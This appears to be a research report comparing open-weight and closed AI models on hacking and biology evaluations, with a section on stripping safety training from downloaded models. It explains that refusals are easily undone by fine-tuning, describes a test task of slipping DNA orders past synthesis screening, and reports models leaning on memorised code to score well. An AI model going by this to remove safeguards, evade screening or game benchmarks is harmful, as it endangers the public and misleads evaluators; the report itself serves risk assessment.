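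The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In the successful runs, it started from a foothold in one application, built new connection paths through the network, coordinated work on several machines and repaired its own scripts when they failed. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

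Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete any of Irregular's scenarios, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. K3's weights came out about seven months after GPT-5.2, so open-weight models seem to have started completing these scenarios about that much later than closed models. By the time GLM-5.3 had completed three scenarios, GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten and Google's Gemini 4 Argon twelve of twelve, although the scenario sets weren't identical.

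Anthropic's own test showed a much smaller gap. Realtid reports that GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), against 56 of 410 (14%) for Mythos Preview. Two equally capable models would often differ by that much by chance. The result is striking because Anthropic has restricted access to Mythos over its hacking ability, while GLM-5.3 is downloadable.

Irregular's findings also raise doubts about tests of vulnerability finding. It planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to identify them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model used code it remembered from training, sometimes for an early clue and sometimes to confirm what it had already found. Cutting off internet access doesn't remove this advantage. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memory inflates the scores of both open and closed models, and its effect on the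 lag between them is unclear.

### Mythos Preview, Astra and Zero Energy

Closed frontier models improved sharply while open-weight models were catching up with earlier closed models. In April 2026, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. An early version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A newer version finished it in six, and was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI reported that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones three times.

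Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on Epoch AI's cyber index, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI later found that GPT-5.6 Sol also jumped far above the earlier trend. AISI's July study matched GLM-5.2 to models from before these jumps, but AISI warned that the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

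OpenAI's closed model GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Goryachev's *GPT-6 Astra Scored 100% on an AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2026). OpenAI ran these tests itself, so the scores may not be directly comparable with CAISI's. A perfect score also means that the benchmark can no longer measure how far ahead the closed frontier is. When OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, Astra scored 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

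AISI meant its Zero Energy range, which it reported on in December, to be hard enough to remain a useful test. The simulated company has three separate groups of Windows domains, for corporate work, management and research. The models started on an attacker's machine with network access but no login credentials, and had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research domain's administrator. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

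Some test conditions favoured the models. A configuration error in the range's router let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI had also turned off a Windows credential-protection feature because it didn't work well with the simulation, Help Net Security reports. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested under the same conditions and still failed.

Accounts of Zero Energy mention only these three OpenAI models, so nobody has published a lag for open-weight models on AISI's hardest test. GLM-5.3 would probably fail the test, since Epoch's index puts the model at a level the closed frontier reached long before GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI has said that open-weight models with comparable abilities may appear in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. If they do, they will have arrived about four to sixteen months after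 GPT-6 Astra's release.

### Token budgets and supporting software

A model's cyber score depends heavily on how long testers let it work. Lyptus Research estimated models' time horizons in hacking, meaning the length of task a model completes half the time, as in METR's scores. GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when Lyptus used a budget of 10 million tokens to re-run the tasks the model had failed, according to the summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*.

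The larger budget raised the horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, or about 1.76 doublings. Lyptus found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months for models released since 2024, so this increase equals roughly ten months of progress. That is more than the 5.7 months by which the open-weight model GLM-5 trailed the closed frontier. Giving the larger budget only to closed models would therefore produce a measured lag of more than 15 months, while giving it only to GLM-5 might show no lag. The 10.5-hour figure is somewhat high because re-running only the failed tasks can add successes but can't remove any.

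Raising the token limit doesn't change the lag if it helps open-weight and closed models equally. AISI tested this on its short tasks by raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task and using its full set of 96 tasks. The open-weight models still matched the same closed models, which makes the four- and five-month figures more trustworthy. The result may not hold for long attacks, where a stronger model may be able to use extra tokens to get past an obstacle that stops a weaker one. AISI has also found that raising the limits changes how fast the frontier appears to move.

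The software around the model, often called a scaffold or harness, also affects the measured gap. It gives the model tools, tracks its progress and decides when to retry. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo found that open-weight models trailed Anthropic's Opus on harder targets but that a good harness closed most of the gap. GLM-5.1, which shares a base model with GLM-5, matched Opus across the board. Iozzo's results suggest that tests with a basic harness can overstate the gap between open-weight and closed models, at least in finding bugs.

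Attackers can also combine models. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) reports that, in ten hacking scenarios, V4 Pro was weaker than GLM-5.1 on its own but approached the problems differently, and the two together could do more than either alone. The open-weight baseline should arguably be what the available models can do together, rather than the best single model's score. The same applies to closed models in principle, but a group combining models from several companies has to get past each company's safeguards.

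Some of the variation in scores comes from scoring rules. On ExploitBench, CAISI uses a setting that automatically nudges models during a run. Epoch AI takes the better result from runs with and without nudging, so its scores differ slightly from those on the benchmark's website. Such differences may explain small discrepancies like the one between GLM-5.2's two scores, but not the absence of code execution in K3's results.

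### What an attempt costs

The open-weight models were much cheaper than the closed models they matched. At the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models being compared always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro cost $0.28. AISI used other hosting companies for the open-weight models, so its costs may have differed.

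An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times on The Last Ones for the price of one Opus run. Repetition helps if a model sometimes finishes, but it helps little if the model keeps stalling at the same place, which limits the value of V4 Pro's low price on that network. Repetition would help more with K3, which finished once in ten tries. At that rate, an attacker would need ten attempts on average, compared with about one and a half for a model that finishes seven times in ten. On a guarded network, each extra attempt would also risk detection.

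The per-task cost figures cover only tasks that both models solved every time, so they don't measure the cost of harder ones. In a November test by the Israeli security firm A Security, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 per confirmed vulnerability, while closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. GLM-5.3 cost $10.49, slightly more than the cheapest closed model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. These figures leave out several parts of a full scan.

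Even on the hardest tests, running a model costs little compared with paying a human team. The median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with the older GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working one-click exploits before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 per exploit. Price will rarely decide whether someone attacks a single valuable target, but it could matter a lot to a criminal who wants to try thousands of small ones.

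### Short tasks against long attacks

Several testers have evidence that open-weight models fall further behind on long attacks. The evaluation company Vals AI found this within a single study, which WIRED reported. Vals built two simulated corporate networks. In the first, a model had to break in through a public website. In the second, it had to compromise one company to reach another's network. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, an OpenAI model that only approved partners can use, achieved 81% of the objectives and a DeepSeek model 73%.

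The difference came from the two-company scenario, where the OpenAI model completed 27 of 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek completed 21 (68%), a gap of 19 points. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* describes the headline figures as averages over the two tests. If Vals weighted them equally, the OpenAI model must have scored about 75% on the simpler network and DeepSeek about 78%, so the open-weight model was probably slightly ahead there. DeepSeek's runs cost $2 to $3 each, against $17 to $46 for the OpenAI model.

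A Security's results fit the same pattern, although the firm tested models inside its own commercial product. It built new web applications with 14 planted flaws per lab, so no model could have seen them in training. V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws, while GLM-5.3 and the best closed model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, each found 86%, a difference of about one flaw per lab. The five closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and the published results list no restricted cyber model. The system gave every model the same 100 leads, so the task was a series of short investigations.

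Long attacks can magnify small differences in skill. Suppose that all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and that a model had one chance at each. If its chance of passing each step were p, its chance of finishing would be p³². Finishing 10% of runs, as K3 does, would require a p of about 0.93, and finishing 70% would require about 0.99. On average, models with these values would complete about 12 and 27 steps, reasonably close to the measured 17 and 28.5. A difference of six percentage points per step is enough to produce most of the gap, so the network results don't by themselves show that K3 lacks some particular skill.

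The real steps aren't equally hard, however. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stopped, which looks more like a specific obstacle than a gradual loss of reliability. K3 didn't reach code execution in any of 41 tasks, which also looks like a missing ability. These two results are the best evidence that open-weight models in mid-2026 lacked an ability the strongest closed models had.

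Short-task tests may also hide differences between models because many score near the maximum. Epoch AI found that this was one reason people thought GPT-5.5 was level with Mythos Preview in April. The gap became visible only on newer, harder benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. An open-weight model that scores near the top of an old benchmark may likewise be further behind than it appears.

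Anthropic's exploit test is the clearest exception, since it involved working attacks and GLM-5.3 almost equalled Mythos Preview. Epoch's Firefox results also show that GLM-5.3 can build exploits for real software when it can use a published fix to locate the bug. The gap on hard exploits was large for K3 in July. It may have narrowed a lot with GLM-5.3 a month later, but it's hard to say how much without a code-execution count for GLM-5.3 from a neutral tester.

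### Whether the gap is shrinking

The estimates so far look like this when ordered roughly by the age of the open-weight model.

| Evaluator and test | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Lyptus Research, task length | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
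| AISI, The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4 Pro | At least 7 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber ability score | GLM-5.2 | A little over 4 months |
| NIST | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI concludes that the gap has narrowed. The evidence is strongest for short tasks, where the gaps of four and five months are both below the 2025 range. The seven-month gap on The Last Ones falls inside that range, so the long attacks don't show a clear narrowing. AISI's comparison at least benefits from one organisation having run similar tests in both years.

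The US government's evaluator, CAISI, estimates a gap of about four months for both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, though the two models were released only two months apart. Epoch's estimate of six to seven months comes from a different index, so it can't be read as a widening of the gap in the AISI or CAISI series. CAISI and Epoch differ by two to three months on the same model, which is about as much as the midpoint of AISI's estimates fell, from 8 months to 5.5. An analyst who uses one evaluator for 2025 and another for late 2026 can therefore find either a widening or a narrowing gap.

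These lags also do not fully reflect the jumps of 2026. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release, the closed frontier had not yet reached Mythos Preview. If Epoch's index is right, Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the older trend in April 2026, an unusually large jump that open-weight models still have to cover. If they stay four to seven months behind that trend, they would match Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after its release, between March and June 2027. Epoch's confidence interval for the size of the jump is 3 to 13 months, which widens the range to 7 to 20 months.

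That calculation assumes open-weight developers won't have a jump of their own. Z.ai may already have had one, since GLM-5.3 came within six successes of Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test, less than five months after Anthropic gave its first partners access to Mythos Preview.

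## Measured gaps on biology tests

No official body appears to have published an estimate of how far open-weight models lag in biology, as AISI has for hacking. AISI's estimate of four to seven months comes from cyber tests alone, and there's no good reason to assume it holds for laboratory work. Lags can differ between fields even when the same body does the testing, as in CAISI's results for GLM-5.2.

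In biology, too, testers have published detailed descriptions of the strongest closed models, but the only outside estimate of how far an open-weight model trails them is vague.

### What the tests ask

Most of the detailed scores come from SecureBio, a research group that works on pandemic prevention. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, traditional benchmarks test textbook facts and miss troubleshooting, which is a large part of laboratory work. SecureBio's best-known benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), therefore focuses on troubleshooting. Its 322 questions, many with images, draw on tacit knowledge that people pick up at the bench and rarely write down. The questions leave out overtly hazardous material, so a high score shows skill that would be useful for dangerous work, but the test doesn't cover that work itself.

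VCT is among the three publicly described tests that AI companies use most often in their biological risk evaluations, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. SecureBio has built three more question sets. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with pathogens that experts consider especially worrying. World Class Bio (WCB) has 96 open-ended questions about things that only a handful of specialists know.

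SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on all four in April 2026 and tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its limited release in June. OpenAI's biological content filters were off both times. The June scores below come from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

| Test | Human experts | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, virology troubleshooting | 22.1% on average, each in their own specialty | 52.0% | About 54% |
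| MBCT, molecular biology methods | All scored below GPT-5.5 | 56.2% | About 60% |
| HPCT, work with pathogens of concern | All scored below GPT-5.5 | 64.7% | Not a new high |
| WCB, rare specialist knowledge | All scored below GPT-5.5, except one who answered only two questions | 53.2% | 68% |

The human score on VCT comes from virologists who could use the internet. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of the experts on questions in their own fields. A year later GPT-5.5 outscored every expert, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro already had.

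SecureBio also tests models on agent tasks. In one group, the model writes code for a laboratory robot, prepares designs for companies that make DNA to order, and tries to get an order past their screening for dangerous requests. In another, it works through nine stages of a protein-design project. In a third, it tries to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper describing it.

These tasks are closer than a quiz to what an attacker would need, but all of them are done on a computer. Even if a model plans an experiment well, somebody with a laboratory, materials and practical skill still has to carry it out, and none of the scores measure how often that person would succeed.

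SecureBio also has its own scientists question the models to assess some of what the tests miss. Three scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours with versions of GPT-5.5. In one conversation, the model proposed experiments that largely matched those in a real follow-up study that had not yet been published. The scientists thought the model was probably of limited value to novices because it gave general advice and withheld practical detail, but that experienced people might still get useful direction from it. It is unclear whether an open-weight model with the same test scores would do as well.

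### Scores that have run out of room

As with the older hacking tests, a small gap on a biology test can come from the test's ceiling. GPT-5.5 is already in the 100th percentile of human experts on all four of SecureBio's question sets. If an open-weight model also beats every expert, the two will have the same percentile, however much their abilities differ.

AISI says that models first reached its expert baseline for open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024 and now exceed it by up to 60%. The baseline still helps show that a model has passed a level that matters, but it no longer distinguishes strong models from one another.

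Raw scores on some older tests are close to their limit, which makes the gap between models look smaller. OpenAI's o1 scored around 87% on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which tests the conceptual knowledge behind such weapons, against an expert baseline of 60%, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Under the odds arithmetic that CAISI uses for its ability scores, a model with three times another's odds of answering a question correctly scores 75% when the weaker model scores 50%, a gap of 25 points. When the weaker model scores 87%, the stronger one scores about 95%, and a few badly written questions could hide most of that eight-point gap.

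SecureBio's own tests leave more room for improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol still gets nearly half of VCT and about a third of WCB wrong, so a gap between models on either test can still be meaningful. WCB is probably the best of the four tests for comparing the strongest models, because it also had the largest improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Refusals in the scores

Closed models refuse many questions on biology tests, even when the testers have switched off the outer filters, so their scores depend partly on how the testers score refusals. This problem matters less in most cyber tests.

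If refused questions count as wrong, a closed model's score depends on both how accurately it answers and how often it refuses. Dropping refused questions instead leaves a smaller set that may be easier or harder than the full test. On WCB, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% on the questions it answered, ahead of GPT-5.5's 53.2%. But GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions, and counting those as wrong would lower its score to about 48%, behind GPT-5.5. An open-weight model that answered every question and got half of them right would score higher than GPT-5.4 if refusals counted as wrong, but about seven points lower if they were dropped.

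Excluding refused questions from scores can produce misleading lags. Claude Opus 4, released by Anthropic in May 2025, refused over 90% of HPCT questions but beat GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. An open-weight model that equalled GPT-5.5 on HPCT in June 2026 would therefore appear to be 13 months behind by the matching method. SecureBio marks such scores on its charts, and lag calculations should exclude them.

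On agent tasks, it is also unclear what counts as a refusal. GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused in 23% of its attempts at the screening task, but it usually submitted a partly correct answer anyway. In the planning stage of the protein-design project, it said it was refusing in every run, then often produced an "alternative" plan that met many of the original request's criteria. Counting those runs as refusals would understate what a user got out of them.

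For the screening task, the closed baseline depends on which version of GPT-5.6 Sol an analyst assumes the attacker has. The version that OpenAI planned to launch refused outright, which would put the baseline at zero. A version without learned refusals or filters set a new high score, reliably finding a known method that SecureBio considers inconvenient to carry out in practice.

### Turning biology scores into months

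SecureBio's public dashboard of results covers more than three years, nine model companies and over a dozen measures. SecureBio says it runs every evaluation with identical configurations, which removes one of the main reasons lags from different testers disagree. The dashboard also has a Bio Capabilities Index, which combines the scores by the same method as Epoch AI's general index. An analyst can apply the matching method to either the index or the separate tests.

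SecureBio's posts on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't state a lag, and their text focuses on closed models, but their results show how precise a lag from these tests could be. The best score in the VCT results rose from 43.8% for o3 in April 2025 to 52.0% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, or about 0.7 points a month. At that rate, a two-point difference in an open-weight model's score would change its lag by about three months. SecureBio's sampling error on GPT-5.5 is only 0.3 points, equivalent to about two weeks, so most of the uncertainty would come from how the testers ran each model.

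SecureBio's own results for GPT-5.5 on WCB differ by about six points. In April it reported a score of 53.2%. In June it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's 68% was about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies about 59% for GPT-5.5. Refusals explain only part of the gap at most, because GPT-5.5 refused 4.9% of the questions in April, and excluding those would raise its score to no more than about 56%. The April test used a pre-release version, and the finished model or a different set-up may have scored higher. An open-weight model that scored 57% would be ahead of GPT-5.5 by the April figure but behind it by the June one.

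The full VCT also requires a model that can read images, but SecureBio publishes a separate score for the text-only questions. Text-only open-weight models should be compared with closed models on that subset. Otherwise, the measured lag will partly reflect their inability to read images.

The two science benchmarks in CAISI's general evaluations are a poor substitute for a dedicated biology test because both mix biology with physics and chemistry, and neither tests practical laboratory troubleshooting.

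### SaferAI's evaluation of GLM-5.2

In the most direct comparison, the safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber and on dual-use biology, which can serve either research or harm. It found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relied on TechCrunch's reporting.

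"A few months" is imprecise, but the release dates set a minimum for the lag. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, 54 days after GPT-5.5, so if it hadn't overtaken GPT-5.5, it was at least 54 days behind by the matching method. The cyber result fits the estimates from AISI and CAISI, but there is nothing equally precise to check the biology result against. The Next Web reports no scores on individual tests, so a reader can't tell whether SaferAI's biology tasks were hard enough to show a larger gap.

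The refusal results are much clearer. GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyber or biology tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it, so the cyber comparison with Opus 4.7 rests on incomplete data. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". This matters for the choice of baseline because a slightly weaker model that answers every question is more useful to somebody who wants help with a dangerous experiment and can't get round a closed model's safeguards.

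Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and didn't answer TechCrunch's questions about it. The model's supporters point to its defensive value. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Delangue's argument is weaker still in biology. A company can use a model to find and fix flaws in its own network the same day, but a model that is good at troubleshooting experiments doesn't provide a vaccine that quickly.

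SaferAI's result is somewhat out of date because it doesn't cover GLM-5.3. In Axios's account, the announcement of that model was mainly about hacking, so it's hard to guess how much the model improved at biology. An attacker could also fine-tune either model for biology, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in a worst-case study.

### A flatter closed frontier

The hacking ability of closed frontier models jumped several times in 2026, but their recent progress in biology looks more gradual. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models rather than a distinct step up in biological capability. The same model had solved AISI's hardest network in every run.

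If closed scores stay flat, an open-weight model can eliminate the score gap and still have a lag of several months. Suppose the best closed model reached 54% on VCT in June 2026 and no closed model improved on it over the following year. An open-weight model that reached 54% in March 2027 would have a score gap of zero but a lag of nine months. A defender preparing in March 2027 would get the same estimate of attackers' abilities from either baseline. The lag would still matter to anyone asking how much warning defenders had from the closed model.

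Flat scores may also mean that the tests are saturating while the models keep improving. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes new tests that OpenAI has been adding. Bio-Probe gives a model the background to an experiment and a hypothesis, and asks for the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. The answers come from 21 results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026 and haven't shared publicly, so a model can't have read them. EUREKA-Bench asks a model to invent a method for a prediction task in computational biology, then scores the method's accuracy and novelty separately. Sequitur Research tested how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own, using harmless organisms as stand-ins.

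These tests should be harder to saturate, but 21 results is a tiny sample, and two models could easily be ranked in the wrong order. Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench are also internal to OpenAI, so outsiders can't run open-weight models on them. Unless OpenAI does so, the newest measures of biological ability will cover only closed models.

### Biological design models

Besides chatbots and other general language models, specialised AI models also matter in biology. Researchers train these specialised models on protein structures or genetic sequences and use them to predict a molecule's shape or propose new molecules. Many of the strongest are public. The University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design released RFdiffusion3 as open-source software in December 2025. It is about ten times faster than its predecessor and does work that previously took several specialised models, according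 to the *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

When the best available tool is a free download, the closed and open-weight baselines are the same and the lag is zero. Not every design model is freely available. Google DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 3, its structure predictor, in November 2024 but gave the weights only to academics who applied for them. Still, an analyst who assumed that protein design has the same lag of several months as hacking would overestimate how much time defenders have.

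Safeguards also work differently for these tools, which mostly take sequences and structures as input, so there is no conversation in which the model could refuse a request. A developer can leave hazardous data out of the training set, but people with the weights can train the model further on their own data.

The choice of baseline still matters when an attacker needs help running the tools. Running a design model well takes expertise, some of which a general language model can supply. SecureBio's protein-design project measures this by having a language model choose and run tools such as ProteinMPNN, which proposes sequences for a given protein shape. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on every stage it attempted, but it refused the highest-level planning. An expert who already knows the tools has little need for a language model, so the open baseline is the frontier for that attacker. A less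 experienced attacker also depends on the assistant, and closed assistants are probably still ahead by the few months that SaferAI found.

Language models may also weaken the protection that comes from withholding a biological design model's weights when its method is published. In the task of rebuilding a biological AI tool from its paper, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered an average of 82% of the original tools' published performance. This result doesn't show that it could do the same for the largest design models, which need far more data and computing power to train.

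## Removing the safeguards of a downloaded model

Testers usually score an open-weight model as its developer published it, but an attacker can train it further before using it. That training may only remove refusals, which makes abilities the model already had available to the attacker, or it may add new skill. An analyst who uses the open-weight baseline needs some idea of how much each would help an attacker.

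### Why refusals come off easily

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, when the developer trains it on trillions of tokens of text. In a much shorter stage afterwards, the developer teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This changes how the model responds but removes little of what it learned in pretraining, so a model that refuses to explain a laboratory technique usually still has the information.

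*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues (2023), who describe the effect of later training as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. A little more training on a related task can bring those abilities back. Removing refusals therefore takes far less work than building the model, because the attacker only has to undo the shortest stage of training.

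*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen et al., 2025) cites the early findings. In 2023, researchers reported that further training efficiently undid the refusals of Llama 2, then Meta's open-weight model. Others found that year that even fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken refusals. By 2024, researchers could suppress refusals without training the model.

The finding about harmless data means that safeguards can disappear by accident. A company might adapt a model to its own business and publish the result without realising that it now answers requests the original refused. Others remove refusals on purpose and share the results. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. An attacker may therefore be able to download a model that doesn't refuse, without knowing how to train one.

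### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI studied both effects before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers who only measure how often a published model refuses are testing the wrong version, because a determined attacker will change it. They took the attacker's role and trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, with OpenAI's most effective in-house methods.

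The study's hypothetical attacker has technical expertise, can collect specialised data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. Few criminals fit that description, so the results are closer to what a state or a well-funded group could do than to what a typical attacker would do.

The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its score on the GPQA science questions. They then tried to make it more skilled by training it to use a web browser on biology problems and to solve hacking puzzles in a simulated computer terminal.

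The comparison models were OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology only, three open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what someone might get from the hosted model by evading its safeguards. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help with creating known threats.

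| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| Long-answer questions about biological threats | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
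| SecureBio's four question sets, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
| Five small cyber ranges, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

In biology, the gains came partly from removing refusals and partly from added skill. The published gpt-oss scored about zero on the long-answer questions because it refused them, while the fine-tuned version scored above the experts' roughly 20%. Most of that rise must have come from removing refusals. The model improved much less at the harder task of finding errors in protocols. Even with training data made for that task, it stayed below the 54% that a strong expert scores.

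Experts wrote the troubleshooting test's questions from protocols they had used in the laboratory and that nobody could find online. The published gpt-oss already beat the other open-weight models on this test, so its lead didn't depend on the malicious training.

The published gpt-oss never refused on the hacking tests, so any gain there after fine-tuning reflects added skill. Training on 264 puzzles raised its score on professional-level puzzles slightly, within the margin of error. The browser hardly helped either. The fine-tuned model didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. The model failed mostly for general reasons, such as mismanaging time, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to raise the score, and none added more than four percentage points.

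They also estimated how much an attacker could gain by retrying. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. But a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the researchers replaced k with k^α. If α were 0.5, for example, 100 attempts would count as ten independent ones. Their fitted curve implied that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to reach 75% on the professional-level set. That may be practical for a well-resourced group searching open-source code in private, but would probably deter someone who has to stay unnoticed on a live network.

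Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss added little to the risk from models already available, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but one design choice biased the comparison against it. The researchers fine-tuned only gpt-oss and left the rival open-weight models as published, which makes gpt-oss look stronger relative to its rivals than it was. For R1, they partly made up for this by also testing Perplexity's Deep Research, which was apparently built on R1 with web browsing.

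The same choice makes the study less useful for setting an open-weight baseline. The study did not give Kimi K2 or R1 a million dollars' worth of training, which might have put either model ahead of the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The paper also notes that the attempt on gpt-oss may have fallen short because the training sets were small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, and because the supporting software was basic.

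Open-weight models have since passed the level that the fine-tuned gpt-oss reached, at least in hacking. Kimi K2 Thinking, a later release, still scored below gpt-oss on the Cybench hacking challenges in CAISI's tests, but by mid-2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were matching closed models much newer than o3 on AISI's short cyber tasks. The ranges give a cruder comparison. No version of gpt-oss completed any of OpenAI's five small ranges without hints, even though OpenAI rated four of them easy. Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step network once in ten runs.

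There is less evidence in biology. SaferAI estimated that GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind GPT-5.5, which scored about eight points above o3 on virology troubleshooting. If SaferAI is right, GLM-5.2 is almost certainly also more capable than the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks, so nobody had to remove its refusals to reach this level.

This succession of models bears on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing tools already allow. Wallace and colleagues warn that developers also have to consider absolute risk. Each release in a series could add a little to the one before, and together they could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level without any single developer making a notable jump. Developers can detect this buildup by comparing each release with a fixed level, as OpenAI did with o3, but not by comparing it with other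 open-weight models.

### How much skill further training can add

The gpt-oss result suggests that specialised training adds little hacking skill. But if GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came entirely from later training, as Z.ai says, then such training can greatly improve an open-weight model's hacking ability when the people doing it have enough data, computing power and experience.

The two results are compatible. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general agent skills before release, and Wallace and colleagues didn't expect a dramatic shift from more of that training. A model whose developer stopped earlier would have more room to improve. Z.ai's staff also had experience from training GLM-5.2. It's unclear what GLM-5.3's extra training cost, or how much of it an outside group could have reproduced starting from the published GLM-5.2.

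The baseline for a modified open-weight model depends on the attacker. Someone who downloads a model with its refusals already removed gets only the abilities of the published model. A state agency that can afford months of specialised training might get abilities closer to those of the next release.

### The safety gap and model size

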